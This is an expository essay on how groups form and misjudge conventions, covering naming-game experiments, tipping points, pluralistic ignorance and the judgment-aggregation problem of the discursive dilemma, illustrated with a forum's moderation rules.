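Hawkins and colleagues tested these predictions with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three members in turn, typing descriptions of the same four figures into a chat box. Coloured avatars made partner changes obvious. Descriptions got shorter over the rounds with each partner and longer again when the partner changed, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first for the previous partner. Only the model with both levels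 predicts all of these results.

Members of a group also came to use the same words as other members they weren't currently talking to, while agreement within each pair stayed high. The measure was lenient, counting two descriptions as agreeing if they shared one content word, but finer measures gave similar results. Practice at describing the figures wouldn't, on its own, easily explain why members of one group came to use similar words while different groups used different ones. But Hawkins and colleagues can't completely rule out that people treated each partner separately and simply got better at describing the figures.

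Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, found a limit to how well people pass on conventions. Two players who were not allowed to communicate saw the same two coloured squares and scored if they clicked on the same colour. A pair could solve the problem by settling on a ranking of the seven colours used, such as red before blue before green. The researchers then took 21 players whose pairs had formed a ranking and matched each with a newcomer, without telling either player about the other's experience. The experienced players passed on the method of ranking colours, and the new pairs formed a ranking faster, but it wasn't the experienced player's old one. Under the two-level model, one possible reason is that a single earlier partner is weak evidence about what a stranger will do.

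Mohan and Biro took the task from an experiment in which captive baboons, playing in changing pairs, came to share a single ranking. It is unclear whether the baboons understood that they were coordinating. If they didn't, a population can arrive at something very like a convention without the beliefs about one another that Lewis required.

The distinctions people need to make also affect which meanings they settle on. In a further experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, 127 pairs had to refer to shapes with made-up words such as "niwa". Some pairs always had to distinguish very similar shapes, such as two squares in different shades of blue. Others only had to tell blue squares from red ones. In the researchers' simulations of this task, 79% of the words came to stand for a single shape in the first condition and 9% in the second. The human pairs also formed conventions that reflected the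 distinctions they needed. This probably holds for rules too. If a forum has never had to distinguish teasing from contempt, "personal attack" may have no settled meaning there.

### The naming game

In a large group, most members never talk to most of the others, and perhaps nobody is trying to bring the whole group into agreement. The naming game is a simple model of how agreement can develop anyway. Luc Steels devised the original version, and Uzun and Ribeiro (2017), in *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*, give the rules of a minimal one. Each player has a memory for words, which is empty at the start. The players then repeat three steps:

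1. Chance picks one player as the speaker and one of her neighbours as the listener.
2. If the speaker's memory is empty, she invents a word. Otherwise, she picks one of her words at random. She says it to the listener.
3. If the listener doesn't know the word, he adds it to his memory. If he does know it, both players delete all their other words.

Here is one possible game with four players who need a name for a strange shape. The last four columns list the words each player knows after the round.

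| Round | What happens | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana invents "kite" and says it to Ben, who adds it | kite | kite | none | none |
| 2 | Chloe invents "boat" and says it to Dev, who adds it | kite | kite | boat | boat |
| 3 | Ben says "kite" to Chloe, who adds it | kite | kite | boat, kite | boat |
| 4 | Chloe says "kite" to Ana, who knows it | kite | kite | kite | boat |
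| 5 | Dev says "boat" to Ben, who adds it | kite | kite, boat | kite | boat |
| 6 | Ana says "kite" to Dev, who adds it | kite | kite, boat | kite | boat, kite |
| 7 | Dev says "kite" to Ben, who knows it | kite | kite | kite | kite |

From now on everyone will say only "kite", but this result was due to chance. If Chloe had picked "boat" in round 4, Ana would have added it, and the two words would have been tied.

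Once a word is ahead, the rules favour it. Suppose a player who knows only "kite" meets one who knows both "kite" and "boat", and each is equally likely to speak. If the first player speaks, both end up with only "kite". If the second speaks, she says "kite" half the time, with the same result, and "boat" half the time, after which both players know both words. The probability that both end up with only "kite" is therefore 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4. The more players there are who know only "kite", the more often these meetings happen.

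*The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) reports that in the naming game, when a large population uses two words and anyone can meet anyone, the word with more users always wins. If players instead copied one another at random, a word used by 40% of them would eventually win 40% of the time. In the naming game, if the other 60% used the rival word, that word would practically never win. So even a mild tendency to wait for confirmation before switching can turn a modest majority into unanimity.

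Experiments with people have produced much the same patterns. In Garrod and Doherty's *Conversation, co-ordination and convention* (1994), people played a maze game in which they described their positions to one another. According to Baronchelli, groups of up to ten people who talked in changing pairs took longer to agree than isolated pairs, but their way of describing positions ended up more stable and worked more often.

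Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli's *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015) tested the naming game more directly, with groups of up to 96 people. In each round, two players saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each then saw what the other had typed, but nothing about the rest of the group, and moved on to another partner. The whole group came to use one name when anyone could meet anyone, but different regions of the network settled on different names when players met only near neighbours.

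A group with strong cliques can therefore have several conventions at once. In Uzun and Ribeiro's simulations with 1,000 players, every game ended in agreement when at least 30% of each player's links led outside her clique. At 20%, fewer than a third of the games, but still some, never reached agreement. The players in these models are also equals, unlike people in real communities. Baronchelli describes a study of how Twitter users came to mark a repeated message with "RT" or "via". Many alternatives were available, but the successful ones came from active, well-connected users at the core of the network.

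### When a minority overturns a convention

People who never stop deviating can overturn a convention that survives occasional deviation. Researchers model such people as a committed minority, players who always say their own word and never adopt another. Baronchelli reports that in the two-word naming game, a committed minority of about 10% is enough to overturn a word that everybody else uses. Estimates from other models range from 3% to 40%, depending on the models' assumptions (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022, *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*).

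In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola and colleagues let groups settle on a name and then introduced committed minorities of various sizes, who pressed for another. Andrighetto and Vriens report that minorities of less than 25% never succeeded and minorities of 25% or more always did. Near that threshold, a few extra people could therefore determine whether a group kept its name or switched to the new one.

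Other experiments suggest that the threshold is not always 25%. In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021) ran 20 groups of twelve players, of which two, three or four were computer programs. The programs first helped to establish one of two options, then switched to the other and kept choosing it. In 16 groups everyone eventually switched, usually quickly once the change began. But one group in which the programs made up exactly 25% did not switch in 24 rounds. The researchers' model also suggests that minorities below 25% can change the group's choice if the other members are sensitive enough to trends.

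Unlike the players in the naming game, the players in these groups saw what share of the group had chosen each option in the last round. An option's share strongly influenced their choices, but they also tended to repeat their own last choice and to follow whichever option was gaining. The group earned its bonus only if everyone agreed, so once some members clearly wouldn't switch, the others had to give in for anyone to collect it. Many real groups don't have to be unanimous, so a stubborn minority might have much less power in them.

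In a third experiment, which Andrighetto and Vriens also describe, players had to match on Blue or Green, and the researchers planted nobody among them. Everyone preferred Blue at first, but the researchers gradually made Green more valuable to some players. In 23 of 24 cases, a model with a threshold of 35% correctly predicted whether the group would change. Thresholds seem to be real, but where they lie depends on what people can see, what they want and what they lose by differing from the group.

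### Why large groups draw similar categories

The players in these games had to agree on a name for one thing or choose between two options. Agreeing on a rule such as "No personal attacks" is harder, because it divides a continuous range of remarks into those that count as attacks and those that don't. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, studied how groups draw such lines. They recruited 1,480 native English speakers in the United States and randomly assigned them to 80 pairs and 15 groups of each larger size (6, 8, 24 and 50 people).

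Players labeled shapes from a series of 1,500 that changed gradually from one to the next, without natural boundaries. In each round, group members were randomly paired, and one of each pair was the speaker. Both saw the same three shapes, but only the speaker saw one of them highlighted. The speaker typed a label of at most six characters, and the partner tried to pick that shape. Each player earned 10 cents for a correct pick and lost 1 cent for a wrong one. Everyone played at least 100 rounds in an hour and never saw the same shape twice, so anyone who reused a label was grouping different shapes under it. Players didn't know how large their group was.

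They came up with nearly 5,000 labels, and each group typically settled on three to five of them. To compare two groups, the researchers divided the number of labels that both used by the number that at least one of them used. If one group has "crab", "bunny" and "sofa" and another has "crab", "bunny" and "bird", they share two labels out of four, or 50%. Separate pairs shared only 6% of their labels on average, and also divided the series of shapes in different places. Separate groups of 50 shared 50% of their labels and drew similar boundaries, though no one in one group had communicated with anyone in another.

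This is surprising, because a larger group contains more people with odd ideas, and its members did encounter more labels. Many theorists had expected this variety to make larger groups less predictable. Guilbeault and colleagues' explanation is that a few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently, while the great majority occurred to very few. A label spreads once a critical mass of the group, which they put at 25%, has thought of it.

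Some invented numbers show how group size matters. Suppose 40% of people would think of "crab" for a certain shape. In a group of 50, "crab" reaches critical mass if at least 13 members think of it, and the chance of that is about 99%. A label that only 2% would think of has practically no chance. But in a pair, one person is half the group, so whatever either of them types first may catch on. Since there are thousands of rare labels, it will often be one of those. Separate pairs therefore settle on different labels, while large groups nearly always settle on the common ones. Extra rounds made each pair more settled in its own categories but didn't bring the pairs closer to one another.

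"Crab" doesn't seem to have won on its appeal as a description alone, because pairs regularly failed to adopt it even when one of them tried it. Guilbeault and colleagues also ran six groups of 24 in which 37% of the players were secretly working for them. They had trained these players to use rare labels, including "sumo" for the shapes that others usually called "crab". Players came up with "crab" in all six groups, but "sumo" beat it every time, and the planted labels also won across the rest of the series. The six groups shared 58% of their labels with one another, compared with 35% for ordinary groups of 24.

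A label's frequency can therefore matter more than its appeal. In the ordinary groups, though, the frequencies came from what the players already had in common. They were all American and had grown up speaking English, so it isn't surprising that many of them thought of the same few animals. The experiment shows that larger groups bring out the most common ideas in a population. Large groups from different cultures might settle just as reliably on different categories, but the experiment doesn't test that.

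### What payment for matching leaves out

Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that future research could use their findings to make decisions about acceptable content on social media more consistent. This might not work as well for "personal attack" as for "crab", for several reasons.

Players in most of these games don't care which label the group adopts, but people who argue about a moral term usually care about the result, because it determines what they may say or what others may say to them. Baronchelli describes an experiment by Michael Kearns and colleagues in which 36 people had to agree on red or blue, and each player's reward depended on which colour the whole group adopted. When half of the players stood to gain more from red and half from blue, the group agreed in only 57% of trials, even though everyone lost by failing to agree.

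The Grouping Game also has a right answer in every round, which is the shape the computer highlighted. Moderators deciding whether a comment is a personal attack have no such answer to be checked against. A forum could instead pay them for matching each other's decisions, but this would reward them for predicting the usual verdict. A moderator who thought that verdict unjust would lose money by saying so, and if she went along with it, the results would make her look as if she agreed.

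Finally, players have no reason to think a partner who types "bunny" has done anything wrong. In Bicchieri's terms, the games can create empirical expectations, but they don't measure normative ones. Andrighetto and Vriens similarly note that researchers have mostly studied tipping points in conventions. To change a social norm, people may also have to risk disapproval and change their minds about what others think is right. Even if a quarter of a forum's members could rename its joke thread, that would be poor evidence that they could make insults acceptable.

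Agreement between groups also does not show that they have drawn a line in a good place. The groups of 24 agreed with one another most when the researchers had planted the labels.

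## How much disagreement lies beneath a group's apparent agreement?

Players who all type "crab" for the same shape have agreed on a label, but each may have a different idea of what makes something a crab. Such differences are easy to miss in ordinary life, because people who apply a word to the same things have little reason to ask each other what they mean by it. Similarly, if everyone on a forum obeys the ban on personal attacks, an observer can't tell who agrees with it, who merely puts up with it, and who thinks it means something else.

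### How many concepts of a finch are there?

*Avoiding Conflict* (2021) discusses Marconi's view that people's knowledge of many words differs with their expertise, while their knowledge of a word like "spoon" is much the same. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tested how far people share the concepts behind familiar words. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Participants answered every question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

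People gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, so they weren't answering at random. Yet two people picked at random were about as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical question. This could mean that everyone has a private concept of a finch, or that a handful of concepts are each common. To find out, the researchers used a statistical model that sorts people into clusters and balances two considerations:

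- *Simplicity.* Before it takes any answers into account, the model gives the *n*th person a chance of 1/*n* of starting a new cluster. Otherwise she joins an existing one, most probably a large one. The hundredth person therefore has only a 1% chance of starting a cluster.
- *Fit.* People in one cluster should give similar answers, allowing for about as much inconsistency as individuals showed between their own first and second answers. If someone's answers fit no existing cluster, a new one becomes more probable despite the cost in simplicity.

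With about 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. Under the simplicity rule alone, one would expect about five clusters among 100 people, so the lowest estimates are not very informative. But the results were similar when the researchers treated every possible grouping as equally likely beforehand. The probability that everyone shared a single concept was also close to zero for every word.

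A sample of 100 will miss some rare concepts. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch, and Marti and colleagues borrowed their solution. In its basic form, the estimated total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of clusters found among n people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one member, and f₂ is the number with two. If 100 people form ten clusters, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate is about 14. Many one-person clusters suggest that others are still missing. With a refined version of this formula, the researchers concluded that even common nouns have "at least ten to thirty" variants in the population.

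How often people differ depends on how common each variant is, not just on how many variants there are. If nine people in ten had the same concept, two people chosen at random would share it 81% of the time, however many rare variants there were. Marti and colleagues estimated the chance that two people share a concept at roughly 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians.

Few participants seemed to realise this. They expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their guesses rose only when the true share was above 80%. Even when almost nobody shared their answer, most participants thought they were in the majority.

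In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about features of the same animals and politicians, and the model found similar numbers of clusters. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that these people may disagree about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals.

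It is also unclear whether these are differences in *meaning*. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin would probably still point to the same birds if asked to find a finch. On Putnam's view, they are talking about the same thing. The experiments therefore show that people associate different things with a word, but not necessarily that they apply it to different things. This is less reassuring for "personal attack" than for "finch", because there are no experts to settle what counts as a personal attack.

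People can also disagree in two ways about what a word applies to. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, asked 250 psychology students in Belgium which of 24 items belonged to each of eight categories, including fruits, tools and sports. If everyone judged sports by how strenuous they are and differed only about how strenuous a sport has to be, people who counted darts as a sport would nearly always count hiking too. Someone who accepts darts and rejects hiking is probably using a different criterion, such as whether the activity has rules. Verheyen and Storms call a difference in cut-offs vagueness and a difference in criteria ambiguity, and they found both, even though the students were fairly similar to one another.

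On the bicycle forum, members who all judge remarks by how much they hurt, but draw the line in different places, could compromise on a line in between. That compromise wouldn't satisfy a member who thinks any remark about the person instead of the argument is an attack, however mild. She would count "you always say that" as an attack, but might not count a savage review of someone's brake repair. The same two kinds of disagreement can arise among people who label data for AI systems.

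### Do shared labels make people think alike?

If people who have used the word "penguin" all their lives still think of penguins differently, sharing a word evidently doesn't give them identical concepts, but it might bring their concepts closer. Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Mind Melds*, tested this with made-up shapes of two easily distinguished kinds. Some of the 129 students in their first experiment started with a matching task, in which they saw a shape and, a second after it disappeared, picked it out from a pair. One group heard "a talp" or "a gek" with each shape, depending on its kind, while another heard white noise. A third group skipped the task. Everyone then arranged 20 shapes on a screen, putting similar ones close together in as many clusters as they liked.

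The labels gave no information beyond what people could see. Even so, people who heard them were more likely to sort the shapes into exactly two clusters (53%, compared with 33% of those who heard noise and 20% of those who didn't do the task), and their arrangements were more alike. The researchers measured this similarity by correlating the distances between all pairs of shapes in different people's arrangements. A second experiment, with 122 people and distorted circles and squares, had a similar result.

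| Before sorting, people | Average alignment, unfamiliar shapes | Average alignment, circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| matched shapes and heard labels | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| matched shapes and heard noise | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| did not match shapes | 0.11 | 0.21 |

In the first experiment, people who heard labels separated the two kinds of shape more sharply, and this accounted statistically for the whole difference in alignment. In the second experiment, the sharper separation accounted for only part of the difference. Suffill and colleagues did not test whether another marker, such as a colour, would work as well, and they acknowledge that white noise is an imperfect substitute for a spoken phrase.

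The effect seems real but small. Even the people who heard labels arranged the shapes quite differently from one another, although there were only two obvious kinds of shape. A common word may mainly teach people which things belong together and leave each person free to think about them in their own way.

### When members misjudge one another

People can also agree without knowing it. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm that they think the others accept. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes an early study in which Daniel Katz surveyed white fraternity members at an American university. Most said they had no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, yet most consistently voted to exclude them. The members who had no objection wrongly thought they were outnumbered.

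This error can occur alongside the one Marti and colleagues found, though the two may look like opposites. Their participants overestimated how many people agreed with them. Suppose that 80% of a forum's members dislike sarcasm, and that those members guess 50% dislike it while the rest guess 30%. Each side's estimate leans towards its own view, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Both estimates are also far too low, and only this underestimation could keep an unpopular habit going.

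The best-known example is student drinking. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that students at Princeton University rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both the average student and their own friends. If everyone had judged correctly, the average of the students' own ratings would have matched their estimate of the average student. Students also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another. Over time, the men's own attitudes moved towards the position they had wrongly attributed to everyone else, so their mistake was partly self-fulfilling.

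Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested whether telling students about the mistake would reduce their drinking. Groups of new students at Princeton watched a short video about drinking and then had a 20-minute discussion. Some groups learned about the earlier findings and talked about why students misjudge one another. Others talked about making responsible decisions. Four to six months later, 143 of the students reported how much they drank. Those who had learned about pluralistic ignorance reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, and the others reported 5.05.

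The evidence is weaker than the size of this gap suggests. The result only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance, it relies on students' own reports, and the study had no group without a discussion. The discussion doesn't seem to have worked by correcting students' estimates, because the difference between their own comfort and the comfort they attributed to the average student shrank equally in both conditions. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that students who knew others had doubts felt less pressure to conform, even if they still thought the average student was fairly comfortable.

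### Saudi men and women's work

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) provides stronger evidence from Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. The researchers invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh to sessions of 30 men from the same area, each of whom knew about half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then rewarded the men for guessing correctly how many in the room had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low.

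Half of the men then learned the true number. Each man next chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who hadn't learned the number, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had learned it, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated support.

When the researchers phoned three to five months later, the informed men were also more likely to report that their wives had applied for a job outside the home (about 16%, against 6%) or interviewed for one (about 6%, against 1%). The study was too small to show whether more wives had found work. In another experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. 18% chose the malls, but the share was 15 points higher among women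 who had first learned that most young married men approve of women working outside the home.

The men seem to have answered honestly, rather than telling the researchers what they thought researchers wanted to hear. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national survey of about 1,500 men, where 82% of those asked directly agreed with the statement. Other respondents said only *how many* positions on a list they supported, not which ones. For some of them, the list included women's right to work outside the home. If adding it raises the average count from, say, 2.0 to 2.8, then about 80% must support it. The actual estimate was 80%, close to the 82% from direct questioning.

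The three quarters who guessed too low include men who were only slightly wrong, so the figure doesn't show that most of them thought they were outnumbered, as pluralistic ignorance strictly requires. But people have different thresholds for following a norm, so a moderate error could stop some men from acting.

The wording of the question matters too. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students at King Saud University, which largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women working. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how mothers' work affects family life. A man can think that women should be *allowed* to work and still have serious doubts about the effects at home, so agreement on the first question may hide disagreement on the second.

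Andrighetto and Vriens describe three signs of a strong norm: members' expectations agree with one another, are close to the group's average, and are accurate. Under pluralistic ignorance, expectations can agree and still be wrong. Such a norm may look strong but be fragile, which would help explain why a single number changed some men's decisions.

### Why silence is not consent

In another survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, many Saudi men said they rarely talked with male friends and relatives about whether women should be allowed to work. Those men badly misjudged how much support there was for allowing it, while men who often discussed the question made only small errors. Silence probably lets such errors persist, because people take it as a sign of agreement.

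Members often keep quiet because they fear the consequences of dissent. Their silence can mislead even people who are keeping quiet for the same reason. In Miller's example, nobody asks a question after a confusing lecture. Each student knows she is silent because she is afraid of looking stupid, but assumes the others are silent because they understood. The people who do speak can also give a false impression of the group. Prison guards and inmates with hardline views were especially likely to see themselves as spokesmen for their side, so both groups seemed more hostile to each other than they were. On a forum where fifty of a thousand members write most of the posts, the other members may infer the group's norm from those fifty.

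Members may also stay silent because they have no words for what is wrong. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. Her central example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor repeatedly molested her, and she eventually left her job. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could only cite personal reasons for leaving, and the claim failed. Wood and other women later compared their experiences, found that many of them had similar stories, and chose the name "sexual harassment".

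Fricker does not consider every missing word an injustice. Someone whose illness no doctor yet understands may be just as unable to explain herself, but that is bad luck. Wood suffered an injustice because women had played too little part in forming the ideas everyone used to understand working life. The professor may not have had the concept either, but lacking it did him no harm.

Rebecca Mason has objected that people in Wood's position may understand their experience well enough among themselves but lack a word that others will accept. This seems right in many cases, and it means that a group's shared vocabulary can leave out words that some of its members already use with each other. For example, women on the bicycle forum might keep getting polite explanations of things they obviously know. No single reply is a personal attack, so they have nothing to report under the rules, even if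 they have their own name for the pattern.

An anonymous survey can reveal an opinion that people are afraid to express, as it did in Riyadh. It is much less useful when people have no words for a problem, because somebody needs those words to write a question about it. A survey at Cornell in 1970 could have asked every woman whether she was satisfied with the rules on conduct at work and might still have missed the problem.

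### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

A group might respond to all this hidden disagreement by trying to bring everyone to one view. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer propose a less demanding goal in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). They call it meta-consensus, which is agreement about the disagreement itself. It can take three forms:

- *Agreement on values.* People accept that the values on the other side are legitimate, even if they would rank them differently. A member who wants blunt criticism on the forum accepts that protecting newcomers matters too.
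- *Agreement on beliefs.* People accept that the other side's factual claims are credible and relevant. Nobody may know whether sarcasm drives newcomers away, but both sides agree that it could and that it would matter.
- *Agreement on options.* People agree on which choices are open and how these relate to one another, for example on a scale from deleting nothing to deleting every sarcastic remark.

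A forum could have all three and still be evenly split over the spanner remark. But its members would share an understanding of what they were arguing about, and the losing side could see why a reasonable person might have decided against them. Pluralistic ignorance makes this kind of agreement difficult too, because people can't recognise the other side's view as legitimate if they are wrong about what it is.

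The main objection is about who decides which views are legitimate. Chantal Mouffe, a political theorist, argues that every consensus excludes something and reflects who has power. A meta-consensus could do this less visibly than an ordinary one. If the most active members have decided that the dispute is about candour and kindness, a member who thinks it is about who gets treated as an expert may seem off topic. The group also cannot accept every value as legitimate, because some members may hold values, such as racial supremacy, that the others have good reason to reject.

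Defenders of meta-consensus can reply that it has authority only if people reach it through free discussion among equals and can reopen it later. They can also deny that a view is legitimate and still look for an acceptable concern behind it, such as a fear of losing work. This is a good reply for a minority that knows what it wants to say and can safely say it. It is less helpful to someone in Wood's position, who may have a right to reopen the question but has no words the others would recognise as an objection.

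## Why can a group's norm not be found by adding up its members' judgments?

Discussion may leave the forum split, and its moderators still have to decide how to handle the spanner remark. They could vote. Suppose three moderators agree that a remark is a personal attack if and only if it is both about the person and hostile. Ruth thinks the spanner remark is both. Hamid thinks it is about the person who asked, but only teasing. Joan thinks it is hostile, but aimed at the question.

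| | About the person? | Hostile? | Personal attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Hamid** | Yes | No | No |
| **Joan** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each moderator is consistent, but the majority judgments contradict the definition that all three accept. This happens because the two majorities that voted yes share only one member, Ruth.

The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in courts. Three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether he must pay. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) explains that Kornhauser and Sager were interested in the conflict between two reasonable methods. Voting on the verdict respects the judges' final opinions, while voting on the issues gives the court reasons for its ruling. Philip Pettit extended the problem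 to any group that reasons together and emphasized the contradiction among the group's judgments. He called it the discursive dilemma.

The dilemma also arises when either of two grounds is enough for the conclusion. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes three judges who must order a retrial if there was either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, though a majority rejects each ground.

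### The List and Pettit theorem

Majority voting might simply be the wrong rule. But List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet four conditions that majority voting seems to meet or ought to meet:

- *Universal domain.* The rule gives a result for every combination of judgments the members might hold, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
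- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference who holds which judgments. If Ruth and Joan swapped opinions, the result would be the same.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on a question depends only on the members' judgments on that question, and in the same way for every question. If two votes are enough to establish that a remark is hostile, two are enough to establish that it is not a personal attack.
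- *Collective rationality.* For every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation and never both, and it accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and its negation. The moderators' votes show why the conditions conflict. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the *number* of people who accept a claim matters. Two moderators accept "it is about the person", two accept "it is hostile", and two accept "it is not both". The rule must therefore treat these three claims alike:

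1. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself.
2. If it rejects all three, it has rejected "it is not both", so it must accept "it is both". But then it must also accept "it is about the person", which it has rejected.

The same argument works for larger groups. If one new member thinks the remark is both hostile and about the person, and another thinks it is neither, each of the three claims gains one supporter and they remain tied. Repeating this step extends the result to any larger odd number of members. With an even number, half the group may think the remark is a personal attack and half may think it isn't, so the rule must accept both claims or neither. The argument doesn't assume that the majority wins, so a rule that required two thirds, or even let the smaller side win, would fail too.

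Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, and List and Pettit admit it is demanding. Mongin says there is little to recommend it except that many voting rules satisfy it. Later theorists mostly replaced it with *independence*, which requires the group's judgment on a question to depend only on votes on that question but lets the threshold vary between questions. Independence is easier to justify, because without it whoever sets the agenda could change the forum's answer to one question by adding or removing others.

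The problem remains under the weaker condition. If the questions are connected closely enough, no rule satisfies independence, accepts whatever the members unanimously accept, and avoids making one member a dictator. The questions in the court case are connected closely enough if the judges also vote on the legal rule itself. In *Collective Wisdom*, List describes a related theorem that drops anonymity and keeps systematicity. The only rules left are dictatorship and its inverse, in which the group always believes the opposite of what one member believes.

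### Ways out of the dilemma

Every way out gives up one of the four conditions.

| Procedure | Result for the spanner remark | What the forum gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and draw the conclusion from them | It is a personal attack | Systematicity |
| Vote only on the conclusion | It is not a personal attack | A view on the premises |
| Accept only claims with more than two thirds of the votes | No ruling | A view on everything in dispute |
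| Let a head moderator decide | Whatever she thinks | Anonymity |
| Discuss until opinions fall into a suitable pattern | Depends on the discussion | Universal domain |

Voting on premises gives the forum a verdict with reasons that it can apply to later cases, but the verdict can be one that nobody supports. List and Pettit imagine three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should give it up if three premises are true: the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so each premise passes by two votes to one. The vote therefore commits them to giving up the pay rise, although each worker opposes this because they reject one of the premises.

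It also isn't always clear which claims are the premises. Hamid might be surer that ordinary teasing is not a personal attack than he is about what counts as hostile, and so reason backwards from the verdict. The forum could do the same by keeping the majority's verdict and overruling the majority on hostility, but this relaxes systematicity just as much as voting on premises does. Alternatively, when the moderators notice the contradiction, they could hold a straw vote on which judgment to revise. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, points out that this can fail too, because majorities may prefer the first revision to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

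Voting only on the conclusion is simpler, and it never overrules the majority's final opinion. But if the member who reported the remark asks why it is allowed, the moderators can't tell her that it wasn't about her or that it wasn't hostile, because most of them disagree with each of those answers.

A threshold above two thirds is enough to prevent contradictions here. If more than two thirds of the members accept each of three claims, fewer than a third reject each one. Even together, the rejecters are fewer than the whole group, so at least one member accepts all three claims. Her judgments are consistent, so the group's are too. But three moderators can meet this threshold only by being unanimous, so their forum would leave many reports undecided.

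Deliberation can help without producing agreement. Suppose that after discussion Joan decides the remark was neither hostile nor about the person. The moderators now form a line from strict to lenient, with Ruth at one end, Joan at the other and Hamid in the middle. Majorities hold that the remark is about the person, that it isn't hostile, and that it isn't a personal attack, which is Hamid's view. On every question, the members who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no, a pattern List and Pettit call unidimensional alignment. With an odd number of members, the one in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments are as consistent as that member's.

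Members who apply the same standard and differ only about where to draw the line are already aligned in this way. Those who use different standards often aren't, and they probably need a procedure most. List reports some evidence that deliberation moves people towards alignment, but he accepts that even an ideal panel of experts may never reach it. Members might also appear aligned because some have stopped saying what they think.

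### Does a group have judgments of its own?

If the forum votes on the premises, it judges the spanner remark to be a personal attack, although two of the three moderators think it isn't. Another forum whose moderators had the same opinions but voted only on the conclusion would hold the opposite view. List and Pettit infer that a group's judgment on a question can't be worked out from its members' judgments on that question alone. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that some organised groups, such as courts and companies, are agents in their own right with a degree of autonomy. They claim that the group's attitudes depend on the members' attitudes taken as a whole, not question by question, and they don't posit a group mind that exists apart from the members.

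The argument is more convincing when a group decides over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to lower taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. The forum might rule in March that comments on someone's competence are about the person, and in June that sarcasm is hostile. Those rulings nearly decide the spanner case, whatever the moderators think of it in September. They could reopen an earlier ruling, but if they want to treat members consistently, they can't just count opinions on the new remark.

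This reasoning assumes that a group has to be consistent. Robert Sugden questions that assumption in the title of *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), his critical notice of the book. Flanagan thinks that groups need not be fully rational. A person can tell others what she intends, but a group has no such direct access to its own mind. According to Flanagan, we can identify a group's intention only by applying a rule, such as majority, to its members' attitudes. If the rule produces a contradiction, we should conclude that the group's attitudes are contradictory, not that it has a further, consistent set of attitudes. This may be right about what groups are like, but the forum still has a practical reason to be consistent, because a moderator can't both delete a post and leave it up.

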